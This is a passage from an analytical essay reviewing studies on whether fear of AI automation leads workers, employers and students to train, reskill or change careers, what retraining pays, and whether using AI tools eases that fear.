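The experiment may not have changed the Americans' training plans because it did not frighten them much. They may not have believed the highest figures. At least one worker who had answered 0% read that the average in the occupation was 100%, a figure that probably came from a handful of people. Average fear in the same narrow occupation correlated at only 0.35 between the 2020 survey and the new one. Golin and Rauh measured perceived risk before they gave the information, and their main analysis does not show how far people revised it afterwards.

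The wording probably matters more. The Germans learned what share of their tasks a machine could do, which leaves room for learning to do the rest better. The Americans learned how many points of job-loss risk their colleagues saw, which doesn't help them decide what to learn and may raise p1 as much as p0. The reassuring text about total employment that Arntz and colleagues used also left out the reader's own tasks, and it did not change training plans either. The stated source seems less important, since the Americans' plans hardly differed whether the information was attributed to "experts" or "people like you". But neither study asked how much protection people expected from training, so this explanation remains a guess.

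The questions about training also differed. The Americans estimated their chance of using an adult training programme within ten years, while the Germans estimated their chance of taking a long course or reskilling within two. A warning may change people's plans for the next two years more than their expectations for the next ten. The Germans' interest in reskilling rose too, so they were not thinking only of courses for their present jobs.

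Finally, training may be cheaper in Germany. Under a 2020 law, the Federal Employment Agency can pay up to the full cost of courses of more than 120 hours, depending on company size. The law is meant especially for people whose work can be replaced by technology. If a subsidy cut the paralegal's cost from $5,000 to $1,000, it would be worth her while to take even the course she doubts. Yet 45% of the Germans mentioned money as an obstacle to training, 45% a lack of employer support and 35% a lack of time. Only an experiment that gave the same information in both countries could separate the effect of the country from that of the wording.

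American workers want more training in AI than they get. *Use of Gen AI in the Workplace and the Value of Access* (2026), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's blog Liberty Street Economics, reports a November 2025 survey in which 38% of workers called AI training important, but only 16% had access to it through their employer. Those without training were willing to pay 11.4% of their salary for it on average. For someone earning $60,000, that is $6,840, more than the paralegal's course costs. People may offer more in a survey than they would actually pay, but for many of them the obstacle seems to be a shortage of courses rather than a lack of fear.

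### What employers do with the same news

Much training depends on employers, so their reaction to news about automation matters. Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Beliefs about Bots*, tested this at 1,736 German tax-advisory firms, with a median of nine employees, between November 2024 and April 2025. The experiment used the same official source as the German study of workers. In that source, the automatable share of core tasks was by then 100% for tax clerks, 80% for certified tax assistants, 62% for tax advisers and 57% for auditors. Almost every respondent had guessed a lower share for tax clerks.

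Among respondents who saw all four figures, the estimate for tax clerks rose by 13 points on average. The information raised the share of firms that planned further training for their staff by about five points, from 76%. Plans for specialised courses and certifications rose by only 1.7 points, and plans for other types of training did not rise significantly, so some of the new plans may have been rather vague.

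These employers had little reason to be afraid. After receiving the information, they expected higher revenue and profits, and more of them considered automation an opportunity. They did not plan to hire or dismiss more people. In the formula, the information raised their equivalent of g, the gain from training, rather than p0. News about automation can therefore increase training without any fear if whoever decides on the training expects to profit from it.

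The clerks might see the same 100% as a threat. They would also have less reason to welcome the productivity gains, because the information raised employers' expected profit growth by 2.6 points and expected wage growth by only 0.3.

Beginners may fare worse. Gschwendt and Schilter, in *Automation in the Wake of GenAI*, presented hypothetical cases to recruiters at more than 2,800 Swiss firms. The recruiters planned fewer entry-level training positions when they expected automation, and they made larger cuts when it would affect a larger share of tasks or come sooner. This is consistent with the German result, since a firm can teach its experienced clerks to use AI and, for the same reason, take on fewer apprentices. But young people who can't get a training position can't act on the advice to retrain, even if fear makes them want to.

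### Putting off learning

Fear could also keep people away from training. Lazarus and Folkman distinguish between coping by dealing with the problem and coping by dealing with the feeling it causes. An accountant who feels sick whenever she opens an AI tool can relieve the feeling by closing the tool. If she does this often enough, she will fall behind and have more reason to fear being replaced.

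The US Department of Labor says it designed its free AI course for people who may be "a little fearful of or unsure about AI", according to Axios' *Labor Department launches AI literacy course* (2026). They can enrol by text message.

Not everyone who postpones a course is avoiding it in this sense. The paralegal who doubts the course decides reasonably, given what she believes. Waiting can be reasonable even for someone who trusts the course. Suppose it costs $5,000 and is worth $9,000 if the skill stays useful, but there is an even chance that the next AI model will make the skill worthless. Taking the course now loses $500 on average. If she waits six months to see what the model can do, and the delay reduces the benefit to $8,000, she will take the course only if the skill is still useful, for an average gain of $1,500. To show avoidance, researchers would have to find people who believe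 that learning now would help them but put it off out of fear.

No study discussed here shows that strong fear puts people off learning. If it commonly did, very bad news should have reduced the Americans' plans to reskill, but it did not, and the German workers' plans rose. Neither result rules avoidance out, because seeing a percentage on a screen is unlikely to cause enough dread to make someone avoid retraining. Even where it had the most effect, the information given to the German workers raised concern by only a sixth of a standard deviation.

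In the German group that received no information, workers who thought machines could do more of their occupation's tasks were more inclined to upskill, but only up to about 50% of tasks. Beyond that, their inclination to upskill fell while their interest in reskilling kept rising. They seem to have concluded that a course for their current occupation would no longer protect them and that leaving it might, as the formula predicts. Avoidance is a less likely explanation, because people too frightened to face the problem would hardly be more willing to learn a whole new occupation.

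The nearest evidence for avoidance comes from managers. Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2026) showed 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain one of three videos, which covered AI's productivity benefits, its potential to displace workers, or neither. The displacement video reduced the managers' intention to adopt AI and to recommend it by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, a much larger effect than any on training plans in the German and American experiments. A warning about displacement can therefore turn people against the technology. But these managers were deciding whether to bring AI into their organisations, and they may have wanted to protect their staff. A manager who refuses to introduce a tool at work could still choose to study it.

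### From plans to courses

Almost all these results concern what people say they will do. On average, the German workers put their chance of taking a course of at least 120 hours within two years at 41%. They probably overstated their plans, since 72% of the training Germans take happens inside companies, where the average course lasts 29 hours. The comparison between informed and uninformed workers would still be sound if both groups overstated their plans equally. But informed workers may have overstated theirs more, because someone who has just read that a machine can do three-quarters of her job can easily guess that planning to retrain sounds responsible.

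The study did include one small action at the end, when respondents could ask for more information about courses and funding, and 39% did. Those who had learned about the automation of their occupation were no more likely to ask than the others. Lergetporer and colleagues think this was because people did not feel uninformed about training, which is possible. But if the warning had made them serious about taking a course, at least a few more of them would probably have asked.

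The tax firms show a similar gap. Receiving information about AI raised the share planning to adopt it by 9.4 points, but among respondents who didn't know of AI tools made for tax work, it raised the share who clicked to learn more by only 2.4 points. Since 81% clicked without receiving the information, there was little room for an increase. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 100,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations for *The Adoption of ChatGPT* (2024) and told some of them how experts assessed ChatGPT's usefulness. Workers' beliefs and intentions changed, but their use of ChatGPT changed little. Many said that employers' restrictions or a need for training held them back. Their later study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), found that encouragement and training from employers increase the use of AI chatbots.

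Starting to use a free chatbot is much easier than finishing a 120-hour course, so people probably follow through less often on plans to retrain.

In *How do workers react to increased job loss fears?*, Bachmann and Klauser (2024) found that when workers became more afraid of losing their jobs, they changed jobs and occupations more often but did not take part in more training. The study covers fear of job loss from any cause, including foreign competition and high unemployment. If cheap imports are about to close a factory, its workers have more to gain from finding a new employer than from a course in operating the factory's machines. But AI threatens the same skill at every employer, so changing firms offers less protection and learning something new might offer more.

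*Does skill obsolescence increase the risk of employment loss?*, which followed older workers over time, points the other way. It found that people who felt their skills were becoming obsolete learned more on the job and took part in training more often, which reduced their risk of losing employment. Perhaps workers who fear for their skills train, while those who fear for their jobs look for another one, since a worker who thinks her skills are out of date knows roughly what to do about it. But the study also found that workers report obsolete skills more often in jobs that require constant learning. A software engineer may feel out of date and attend courses because her tools keep changing, and not attend because of the feeling itself.

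### Experiments on generative AI

The two main experiments on workers predate ChatGPT, and newer ones have not yet provided comparable evidence. Betai and Chen (2025) registered an experiment, *Generative AI, the Future of Work, and Policy Preferences*, with online workers and skilled freelancers, mostly in low- and middle-income countries. Participants receive one of six short lessons or none. One lesson covers how AI may disrupt the labour market, another covers the opportunities it offers, and a third teaches people how to use it. These three lessons correspond fairly well to raising p0, raising g and lowering c, so the experiment could show which of these changes makes people more willing to reskill.

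The planned experiment may be too small to detect an effect on upskilling. With 3,500 to 4,000 participants in seven groups, each group would have about 535 people. That gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.17 standard deviations between a group given one lesson and a group given none, but the average effect on upskilling in the German experiment was less than half that size. The planned outcomes also measure stated willingness and intentions rather than enrolments.

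*Skills, Mindsets, and AI*, a trial planned to run from May 2026 to May 2027, addresses avoidance more directly. According to its registration, feeling threatened by AI can make workers engage less with reskilling. The researchers plan to test two brief online lessons, one on people's attitude to the change and one on practical reskilling. If the attitude lesson alone leads more people to take up training, that would suggest that their feelings had been holding them back.

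A more direct test would offer every participant a free place on the same course and record who finishes it. A random half would first read about the risk to their occupation. A random half of each group would then see evidence that the course protects jobs. According to the formula, the warning should raise enrolment mainly among those who have seen that evidence. If fear makes people avoid learning, the warning should lower enrolment even among those who trust the course.

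## Which skills people choose and what retraining pays

A translator who decides to retrain because she fears AI will replace her has to choose what to learn and guess what AI will be able to do by the time she has learned it.

### Four options

| Option | What the translator does | What has to be true | What happens to her professional identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn AI tools and stay | Lets AI write first drafts and finishes more books a year | Clients still want a translator, and order enough extra work to keep faster ones busy | She keeps it, if the tasks she values survive |
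| Supervise or check AI | Corrects machine translations for an agency | AI makes mistakes that only an expert notices, and someone will pay her to catch them | Its meaning changes from writer to inspector |
| Move to less exposed work | Trains as a nurse or an electrician | Robots improve more slowly than software, and not too many others make the same move | She gives up practising it |
| Change nothing | Goes on as before | AI stalls, clients adopt it slowly, or she retires first | She keeps it for as long as the work lasts |

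Learning AI tools is usually the cheapest way to respond to automation, but the advantage shrinks as colleagues learn the same tools. Jobs checking AI translations make good use of a translator's expertise, but agencies will need fewer people for them unless orders grow a lot. These jobs should last longest where the law requires a qualified person to sign the work, as with sworn translations for a court.

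Retraining as a nurse would protect an office worker from better language models, but not from better robots or from lower wages if many other office workers did the same. Staying in her current work can be sensible at 63, when she needs clients to keep choosing her over AI for only a few more years, rather than the decades she would need at 30.

The career changes that rely least on AI's weaknesses tend to require workers to give up the most professional identity, but this depends on what they value. Someone who loves finding the right sentence may mind correcting a machine's sentences all day more than starting over on a hospital ward.

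### Students who stay in computer science

For *Job Anxiety in Post-Secondary Computer Science Students Caused by Artificial Intelligence*, 28 students at the University of Toronto rated statements from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral, and 25 of them also gave short interviews. The average rating was 4.82 for the statement that AI had led or motivated them to upskill, 3.61 for the same statement about reskilling, and 3.21 for having left a field of study or considered leaving one.

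Of the 28 students, 11 rated their stress about AI and their careers at 5 or higher, where 4 is the neutral answer. The researchers emphasize that 23 chose 4 or higher, but that figure includes 12 neutral answers. The average was 4.54, so the 11 must have felt quite strongly.

Thirteen of the 25 students interviewed said that AI had discouraged them from software engineering or development. Most responded by studying AI, through courses, a specialisation or a master's degree. One student "would probably not be doing the AI focus" if the technology were not changing the industry so much. One student thought the field might become overcrowded, and another feared it was a bubble. Students who reskilled often added a subject, such as biology or economics, without giving up computer science. One took up physics to work on quantum computing, believing that the physics would be harder for AI to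 replace than the programming.

Six of the seven international students felt pressure to find a job quickly so that they could stay in Canada. Three of them preferred work to graduate school for this reason, so some of the students who would be hurt most by not finding a job had the least time to train.

The study can't show that anxious students upskill more often than they leave the field, because only people enrolled in a computer science programme could take part. This excluded anyone who had already gone into another field, such as nursing, because of the same anxiety.

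### What workers say they will do

*AI Is Getting Real, But the Real Work Is Still Ahead* (2026), a report by the nonprofit Jobs for the Future (JFF), presents a survey of the general public that JFF commissioned in late 2025. Of the 3,020 Americans aged 16 and over surveyed, 55% did not believe that AI required them to change career path, and 14% were unsure. Another 11% were already changing, 12% were thinking of doing so in the near future and 8% in the longer term. Among people aged 16 to 34, 44% had considered changing careers because of AI, compared with 4% of workers aged 55 and over.

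The 11% is hard to interpret. JFF describes these people in one place as actively changing career paths and in another as having changed their plans. A student who gives up on becoming a web designer has changed her plans without retraining. The question also covers people who are drawn to AI, such as an accountant who leaves to join an AI company.

Many of those who stay don't intend to learn much either. 52% felt no need to acquire new skills, although only 7% thought AI was not significantly changing the importance of any skills. The share who wanted to become more familiar with AI tools fell from 48% to 37% in a year, while the view that AI does more harm than good became more common. Of those who wanted to learn, 62% planned to experiment on their own and 53% to use YouTube tutorials or informal courses, but only 16% planned to pay for a college course. JFF's *Worker Anxiety Over AI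 Is Growing* (2026) reports that 36% of workers had the training and resources they needed to use AI in their jobs, down from 45% a year earlier.

JFF did not ask about supervising AI. Almost half of the professionals in Anthropic's 2025 interviews had considered moving toward that work, but people can consider a move without committing to it.

In a survey by the online course provider edX, 61% of workers were considering upskilling or reskilling in response to AI, while 4% were in AI-related education or training (Bryant, 2025, *AI anxiety drives surge in upskilling among workers*). These figures make the gap between plans and action look larger than it is, because the 61% includes courses on any subject and the 4% counts only people training at the time of the survey. If everyone who trains takes one six-week course a year, 4% at any moment means that about 35% train over the year.

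### What students enrol in

Enrolment is better evidence than plans, because enrolling takes money and time. The National Student Clearinghouse's *Computer Science Enrollment Is Cooling* (2026) reports that US undergraduate enrolment in computer and information sciences fell between spring 2025 and spring 2026, by 8.4% at four-year institutions and 11.2% at two-year colleges, while total undergraduate enrolment grew by 1.3%.

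Enrolment rose in other fields. Health professions grew by 6.0 to 7.1% that spring, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Clearinghouse Enrollment Insights*. For autumn 2025, The Washington Times (2025) reported preliminary increases at two-year institutions of 8.3% in engineering technician programmes and 10.4% in mechanic and repair technician programmes. These increases are roughly what one would expect if students were moving to care and the trades to escape AI.

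But health enrolment had already been growing for two years, so its growth doesn't depend on students who turn away from computing. Some of those students choose related fields instead. The National Student Clearinghouse's *Changing Landscape of Postsecondary Education* counts nearly 80,000 students in data science and data analytics by autumn 2025, and describes these programmes as growing rapidly at four-year institutions. AI that can write a web page can probably also analyse a spreadsheet, so these students seem to be betting that employers will want people who combine technical skills with knowledge of a business.

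The decline in computing also has causes other than AI. Michigan Public (2026) attributes it partly to a fall in international students after federal policy changes disrupted the visa process. That explains the 14% drop in graduate computing in autumn 2025 better than the drop at two-year colleges, where few students come from abroad. A weak job market for programmers would also put students off, whether or not AI had caused it.

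Several of the Toronto students saw graduate school as a refuge, but the EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) reports a sharp decline in master's enrolment in the United States in autumn 2026. The article mentions new limits on federal graduate loans and the cost of study alongside uncertainty about AI in technology fields.

Enrolment figures mostly describe people who have not yet built a career. A 45-year-old programmer with a mortgage faces a different decision from an 18-year-old applying to study nursing. National Student Clearinghouse's *Higher Ed Enrollment Continues Its Comeback After Pandemic Era Dip* does report that short certificates in information technology, health care and skilled trades have become more popular among career changers. Enrolment figures also miss people who teach themselves to use AI at home,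 as most of JFF's would-be learners planned to do.

### The earnings of people who retrained

The most relevant evidence on whether retraining pays comes from *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. It covers courses that the US government pays for under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act and its predecessor, mainly for people who have lost their jobs or have low incomes.

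The researchers started with more than 1.6 million periods of training between 2012 and 2023, of which about 108,000 had complete enough records to use. They matched each trainee with someone who had received only job-search help, had left the programme in the same year, and came from the same broad occupational group and the same fifth of occupations by AI exposure. The two were also as similar as possible in age, sex, education, location and other characteristics. The estimated return is the difference between their earnings in the three quarters after the programme.

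| Trainees | Earnings per quarter before | Gain per quarter over matched workers | Gain as a share of earlier earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Came from more exposed occupations | $10,949 | $1,466 | 13% |
| Came from less exposed occupations | $9,680 | $1,945 | 20% |
| Aimed at more exposed occupations | $11,530 | $1,039 | 9% |
| Aimed at less exposed occupations | $9,340 | $2,272 | 24% |

Workers from exposed occupations gained a good deal from training, and trainees gained more when they prepared for less exposed work.

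Hyman and colleagues put the penalty for aiming at AI-intensive work at 29%, based on returns of $1,039 and $1,466. They describe this as a comparison among AI-exposed workers, but the $1,039 is an average over everyone who aimed at exposed occupations, including people from less exposed ones. The $1,466 also includes exposed workers who aimed at exposed occupations again. Directly comparing trainees who aimed at exposed occupations with those who aimed at less exposed ones gives a penalty of 54% across all backgrounds. The study does not report separate returns by target for workers from exposed jobs, which would be the most useful figures for a worried office worker.

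The term "AI-intensive" is also misleading. Hyman and colleagues rank occupations by how suitable their tasks are for machine learning, and customer service agents, cashiers and office clerks are in the top fifth. A trainee who hopes to become an office clerk therefore counts as aiming for AI-intensive work, even if she never learns to use an AI tool. The less exposed occupations include truck driving and practical nursing, which require a licence. The extra return may come from the licence, in which case it is little evidence of whether avoiding AI pays.

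The classification can produce odd results for paralegals. Legal workers come first in the researchers' ranking of "AI retrainability", which rewards moves to jobs that are better paid and more exposed to AI. One of the jobs that retrained paralegals moved into was insurance claims clerk, which is itself vulnerable to AI.

### Who gets the training

A more basic problem is selection. Suppose two office clerks of the same age, education and pay lose their jobs. One asks for a course and persuades a caseworker that she will finish it, while the other just wants a job. If the first earns more a year later, the course may have helped, or she may be more determined than the other clerk, and the records don't measure determination.

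Hyman and colleagues reply that trainees and the workers they were matched with had earned almost the same before the programme, and that caseworkers' decisions make entry into training partly a matter of luck. But if caseworkers pick the most promising applicants, their decisions make the selection problem worse.

Differences in determination are less likely to distort the comparison between retraining targets. If determination adds $500 to the apparent return in both groups, the true returns are $539 and $1,772, and the gap is still $1,233. The gap would be wrong only if determination differed between the groups. It might, since qualifying as a nurse takes more persistence than learning office software.

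The returns also leave out the earnings people give up while they train. Trainees from exposed occupations spent nearly two quarters longer in the programme than their matches. If a trainee earned nothing in that time while her match was back at work, she lost about $21,000, and with a gain of $1,466 a quarter she would need three and a half years to make it up. Many lose less, since 30% had a job when they entered. The study follows earnings for only nine months after the programme, so it can't show whether the gains last long enough to cover the loss.

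Most of the data predate generative AI, and the positive returns come largely from the latest years, when employers were short of staff and so more willing to hire someone with a new certificate. Beginners in occupations exposed to AI now face weak hiring, so retraining for those occupations probably pays less.

### Whether the same programmes reduced exposure to automation

A second study of these programmes, *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026), is much less encouraging. Jacobs and Canedy used about 23 million records from 2017 to 2023. They scored each participant from −1 to 1, giving equal weight to the change in wages and to whether the new job involved less routine work, mental or manual. They measured routine work because computers and machines mainly replaced routine tasks in those years.

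About 27% of participants returned to the same occupation and 45% to the same industry. These figures are weak evidence about retraining because only about 5% of participants received any. Those who did often changed occupation. Before the programme, the most common jobs among trainees were customer service agent and cashier. Afterwards, 16% were truck drivers and 5% were registered nurses.

Three-quarters of trainees earned more than before, but they had started out earning about half as much as other participants, and people who enter a programme when their earnings are at a low point tend to recover anyway. When Jacobs and Canedy compared trainees with similar people who had not trained, they found that training had a slightly negative effect on the score (−0.009). On average, trainees' new jobs involved somewhat more routine manual work. The paper calls this shift an improvement in one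 passage, but the formula for the score counts it as a loss.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Suppose a customer service agent becomes a truck driver and earns more. Hyman and colleagues count her higher earnings as a return to training. Jacobs and Canedy treat part of that gain as offset because her new work is more routine. Whether her new job is more secure depends on whether self-driving trucks or automated call centres spread faster.

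Both results are uncertain. Jacobs and Canedy could calculate the score for only 7.6% of trainees, and the people they compared still differed in some respects after matching. They also cite earlier randomised trials of American training programmes that found no significant improvement in employment or earnings. Because randomised trials avoid the selection problem, these findings are a reason to suspect that the New York Fed's estimates of the returns are too high.

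Apprenticeships did better, with a matched effect of 0.038. Apprentices have an employer from the start, so they do not need to find one who values their certificate. But employers choose their apprentices, so selection may explain part of the effect, and the estimate is based on only 1,483 pairs. Apprentices' average improvement came entirely from wages, and their work did not become less routine.

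Lawyers and programmers are most often advised to learn to use AI, but neither study estimates how much they gain from doing so. The participants were mostly out of work and earned modest wages, and hardly any of the courses could have covered generative AI.

### Who can afford to move

Someone with two years' savings can train as a nurse instead of having to take the next job on offer. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, estimated how well workers in 356 occupations could cope with losing their jobs. They gave equal weight to workers' easily accessible savings, the share of workers aged 55 or over, the density of jobs where the workers live, and how well their skills transfer to other occupations, especially growing ones.

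Earlier research suggests that people with savings can search longer before accepting an offer, although studies disagree on whether this gets them better pay. Americans aged 55 to 64 who lose a job are 16 percentage points less likely to be re-employed than those aged 35 to 44. Earnings fall more after a job loss for people who live in sparsely populated areas or whose skills are of little use in other jobs.

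Of the 37.1 million workers in the quarter of the workforce most exposed to AI, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average ability to adapt. Another 6.1 million are in the bottom quarter for adaptability, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs.

| Occupation | AI exposure | Share of US workers who are less adaptable |
|---|---|---|
| Web and digital interface designers | 68% | 100% |
| Financial and investment analysts | 50% | 99% |
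| Legal secretaries and administrative assistants | 75% | 37% |
| Insurance claims and policy processing clerks | 54% | 30% |
| Interpreters and translators | 82% | 29% |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants (general) | 59% | 14% |

A demanding skill does not guarantee an easy move to another job, as the case of translators shows. Some retrained paralegals became claims clerks, who are hardly better off than translators.

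Web designers have a perfect score on Manning and Aguirre's measure of how similar an occupation's skills are to those used elsewhere, but many of the jobs most similar to web design are also exposed to AI. If AI affects all of them at once, designers' skills will transfer mainly to other threatened jobs. The researchers acknowledge this and add that if displaced clerks all moved into child care, that occupation could become less secure too. Savings are a more dependable protection because their value doesn't depend on which occupations AI affects.

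Educated workers may also lose a larger share of their pay when they are displaced. One study cited by Manning and Aguirre found that displaced workers with a bachelor's degree lost 20% of their wages, compared with 3% for people who had not finished high school, though another found smaller losses among the better educated.

Averages for an occupation also hide differences between the people in it. A translator who has paid off her house can afford a nursing course that a colleague with debts can't. Occupations whose workers have more savings also tend to have older workers. A 58-year-old accountant may be able to pay for two years of training but has less than a decade to earn the money back, while a 25-year-old colleague has forty years to earn it back but no savings to pay for the training.

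## Whether using AI tools lowers the fear

Surveys have produced conflicting results on whether people who use AI are less afraid of it. Workers who fear AI are often advised to try it, on the theory that people mostly fear what they don't know. Trying a chatbot takes little time or money, so even a translator who can't afford two years of nursing school can do it.

Using an AI tool may calm a translator or alarm her. When she sees it mistranslate a joke, the danger looks smaller, and as she gets better at directing and correcting it, she feels more able to cope. But she may be alarmed to see it finish in a minute a page that would have taken her an hour. The same person can have both reactions in the same week, so the overall effect depends on which is stronger, and that may differ from person to person. The tool's mistakes may also reassure her for less time than her own skill does, because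 the next model may get the joke right, while her skill in directing such tools could stay useful through several models.

### Surveys in which users are calmer

The largest comparison comes from Anthropic's Public Record, the survey of 51,993 Americans that found 64% worried about job loss from AI. Among people who use AI at work every day, 54% were worried, compared with 70% of those who don't use it at all. Education doesn't explain the gap, because more educated people use AI more and were also more likely to be worried. The share who were worried was nearly ten points higher among people with postgraduate degrees than among people who had not gone beyond high school, so education alone would make AI users look more worried than non-users.

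Anthropic suggests that hands-on experience may build skills or reveal AI's limits. Other results from the same survey suggest that users' outlook on technology is a simpler explanation. People who use AI daily both at work and in private, about 6% of Americans, were less worried than the public about each of the 20 listed harms, including terrorism and AI "going rogue". Using a chatbot to draft reports doesn't teach people how likely terrorists are to misuse AI. Nearly two-thirds of these daily users described themselves as early adopters of new technology, compared with 30% of the public, and Anthropic itself thinks their outlook probably explains their lower worry.

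A difference in outlook could explain the whole gap in worry about jobs between people who use AI and people who don't. Suppose half the population are optimists, of whom 42% worry about job loss, and half are pessimists, of whom 82% do. If 70% of the optimists and 30% of the pessimists use AI, then 54% of users and 70% of non-users will be worried, as in the survey, even though using AI hasn't changed anyone's mind.

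*Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion* describes a survey of more than 1,500 American workers by the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a think tank. Respondents said whether they saw AI mainly as a threat, an opportunity or neutral, both for jobs in general and for their own career. Overall, 42% saw a threat to jobs and 24% saw one to their own career. Workers who used AI neither at work nor at home were 31 percentage points more likely than users to see a threat to jobs and 18 points more likely to see one to their own career. EIG suggests that using AI may act as "a kind of exposure therapy".

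If the gaps are raw differences, non-users were about twice as likely as users to see a threat, both to jobs and to their own career. Since a third of the respondents were non-users, about 63% of non-users and 32% of users saw a threat to jobs, and 36% and 18% saw one to their career. The smaller gap for careers therefore doesn't necessarily mean that using AI does less to calm people about their own job.

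EIG also looked at the pessimistic beliefs that America no longer values hard work, that good jobs are hard to find, and that one's own career is unsatisfying. Together these explained more of the variation in fear than AI use did, and much more than characteristics such as age and income. AI use still predicted fear when the model included these beliefs, so pessimism doesn't account for the whole gap between users and non-users. Enthusiasm for technology might account for the rest, but the model did not include it.

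The pattern also appears outside the United States. For *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues surveyed 3,362 public employees in Britain, the United States, South Africa and seven EU countries in March 2025. People who had never used AI at work were more likely to be concerned about job security (23%) than those who had (16%).

These employees mostly used generative AI for routine office tasks. More than 70% of its users wrote emails with it, and direct work with the public was the least common use. A social worker might therefore use a chatbot to write up minutes without ever seeing it do social work. Many had also started using AI on their own initiative. In the EU countries, 65% used generative AI, but only 19% said their organisation had adopted AI, so for most of them, using it did not indicate that their employer planned to replace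 anyone.

### Surveys in which users are more afraid

Makridis found the opposite in Gallup's panel of American employees. In most of the four waves between 2023 and early 2026, people who used AI daily or several times a week were more than twice as likely as people who used it a few times a month or a year to think that technology was "very likely" to eliminate their job within five years. Few people gave this answer, so even the widest gap, in 2024, was only 6.7 points. Makridis (2026) also examines the "somewhat likely" answers in *The Sum of All (Workplace) Fears*, the working paper behind the article, and estimates that fear is 3 to 12.9 points higher among frequent users, depending on the model.

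The extra fear among frequent users depends on how they feel their employer treats them. Among workers who gave the highest rating for being respected at work, it was 6.8 points smaller than among the rest. Among those who felt most strongly that their organisation cared about their wellbeing, it was 11.1 points smaller according to the article and up to 9.0 according to the working paper. In the working paper's most detailed model of respect, frequent use adds about 6 points of fear. If the 6.8 comes from the same model, frequent users who feel fully respected are no more afraid than anyone else. Among infrequent users, respect and care made little difference to fear.

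The differences persist when Makridis follows the same workers over time, which rules out fixed traits such as pessimism as the explanation. He concludes that good managers ease the fear. He may be right, but rumours of layoffs could also make a worker feel less respected and more afraid at the same time. The ratings record how workers felt but don't cover what managers told them about AI, so they only indirectly support his advice that managers should explain what AI is for.

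The panel also followed the same workers over time, so it gives better evidence of how fear affects people at work than the Japanese engagement survey, which compared different people. When workers thought they were at least somewhat likely to lose their job to technology, their engagement was 0.20 standard deviations lower than when they did not, their burnout was 0.18 higher and their job satisfaction was 0.19 lower. A fall of 0.20 would move an average worker to about the 42nd percentile of engagement, a noticeable but modest change.

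Frightened workers were also 4.1 points more likely to be actively looking for another job. ADP Research reports that 31% of daily AI users strongly agree that they are scared AI will replace them, but suggests that some frequent users may be looking for another job simply because they want to use their skills elsewhere.

Consistent with the Gallup result, Hartley and colleagues found more perceived risk among people who use AI for more hours, and among those who program with it rather than write with it. In *AI and Worker Well-Being*, Bryson, Kauhanen and Rouvinen (2026) help to show how much of the fear comes from using AI oneself. They analysed a representative 2023 survey of 5,742 Finnish employees that distinguished workers' own use of AI from its use elsewhere in the workplace.

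| Finnish employees in 2023 | Felt that technology might soon replace their work |
|---|---|
| Used AI in their own work | 15.5% |
| Did not use AI, but others at their workplace did | 13.0% |
| Worked where nobody used AI | 5.4% |

AI users were 10.1 points more likely to feel threatened than people in workplaces without AI. Their colleagues who did not use it were 7.6 points more likely, and the 2.5-point gap between the two groups is small enough to be due to chance. Most of the difference is therefore associated with the workplace, or with the kind of job found in such workplaces, rather than with using AI. Gallup reports something similar for the United States, where 18% of all employees think they are likely to lose their job to AI or automation within five years, compared with 23% in organisations that have adopted AI.

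The Finnish percentages are not adjusted for occupation, and the definition of AI included older tools such as machine translation. After adjusting for occupation, education and many other factors, Bryson and colleagues found that people who called AI somewhat essential to their work were still 6.4 percentage points more likely to feel threatened than non-users. But that comparison combines both kinds of non-users, so it doesn't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the workplace.

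Ford (2026), in *Substance or Spectacle?*, tested whether experience with AI makes people who expect it to affect workers in general more or less likely to expect it to affect them personally. Users could take comfort from AI's failings, or use could make the danger more vivid. He analysed a December 2022 Pew survey of about 5,100 employed Americans. Among those who expected a major impact on workers in general, 59% of heavy users and 49% of lighter users also expected a major impact on themselves. Among those who didn't, about 9% of both heavy and lighter users expected a major impact on themselves.

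Ford concludes that familiarity with AI makes the danger feel more real. But respondents rated only the size of the impact, and people can welcome a major impact. More than a third of them counted as heavy users of AI two weeks after ChatGPT's release, so they can hardly have been thinking mainly of chatbots. His result is therefore weak evidence about how starting to use a chatbot such as Claude affects a lawyer's fear of being replaced.

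### Speed, delegation and productivity

Anthropic interviewed 81,000 Claude users and had Claude infer from each interview how much AI had slowed down or sped up the person's work, and whether the person said that AI was already replacing them or soon would. Fear of replacement was high among people whom AI had slowed down. Among everyone else, it rose steadily the more AI had sped up their work.

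The people whom AI had slowed down don't fit easily with the theory that seeing its limits is reassuring. Some were artists and writers who found AI too rigid for their own work but still expected it to make work harder to find. An illustrator can lose commissions to AI that she finds inadequate if her clients are satisfied with it.

The rise on the other side of the U fits the idea that users are alarmed when they watch a tool do their work. It may also partly reflect occupation, since software developers report large gains and are among the workers most exposed to AI. The interviewers didn't ask directly about speed or job loss, so Claude had more chances to detect both when someone talked at length about work.

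A second study by the company seems to contradict the first. For its Economic Index Survey of 2026, Anthropic linked the answers of about 9,700 Claude users to a sample of each person's sessions, and calculated how often they handed over whole tasks instead of working through them with Claude. People who delegated more were more optimistic about AI's effect on their work over the next year, including its effect on pay, job security, the ability to find a new job, meaning, autonomy and human contact. Only 10% of respondents thought it likely that they would lose their job within 12 months. Of these, 38% gave AI as a reason, or about 4% of the sample.

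The heavy delegators gave higher estimates than other users of the share of their work that AI could do. If experience made them optimistic, it did so by making them feel better able to profit from AI, not by showing them its limits. Consistent with this, they were more likely to say that AI had raised the market value of their skills.

However, the survey could miss fear because Anthropic measured optimism by the share of people who expected a positive effect. Suppose that 40% of light delegators expect AI to improve their job security, 40% expect no change and 20% expect harm, while among heavy delegators the shares are 50%, 20% and 30%. The heavy delegators are then more optimistic by Anthropic's measure, but a larger share of them are also afraid.

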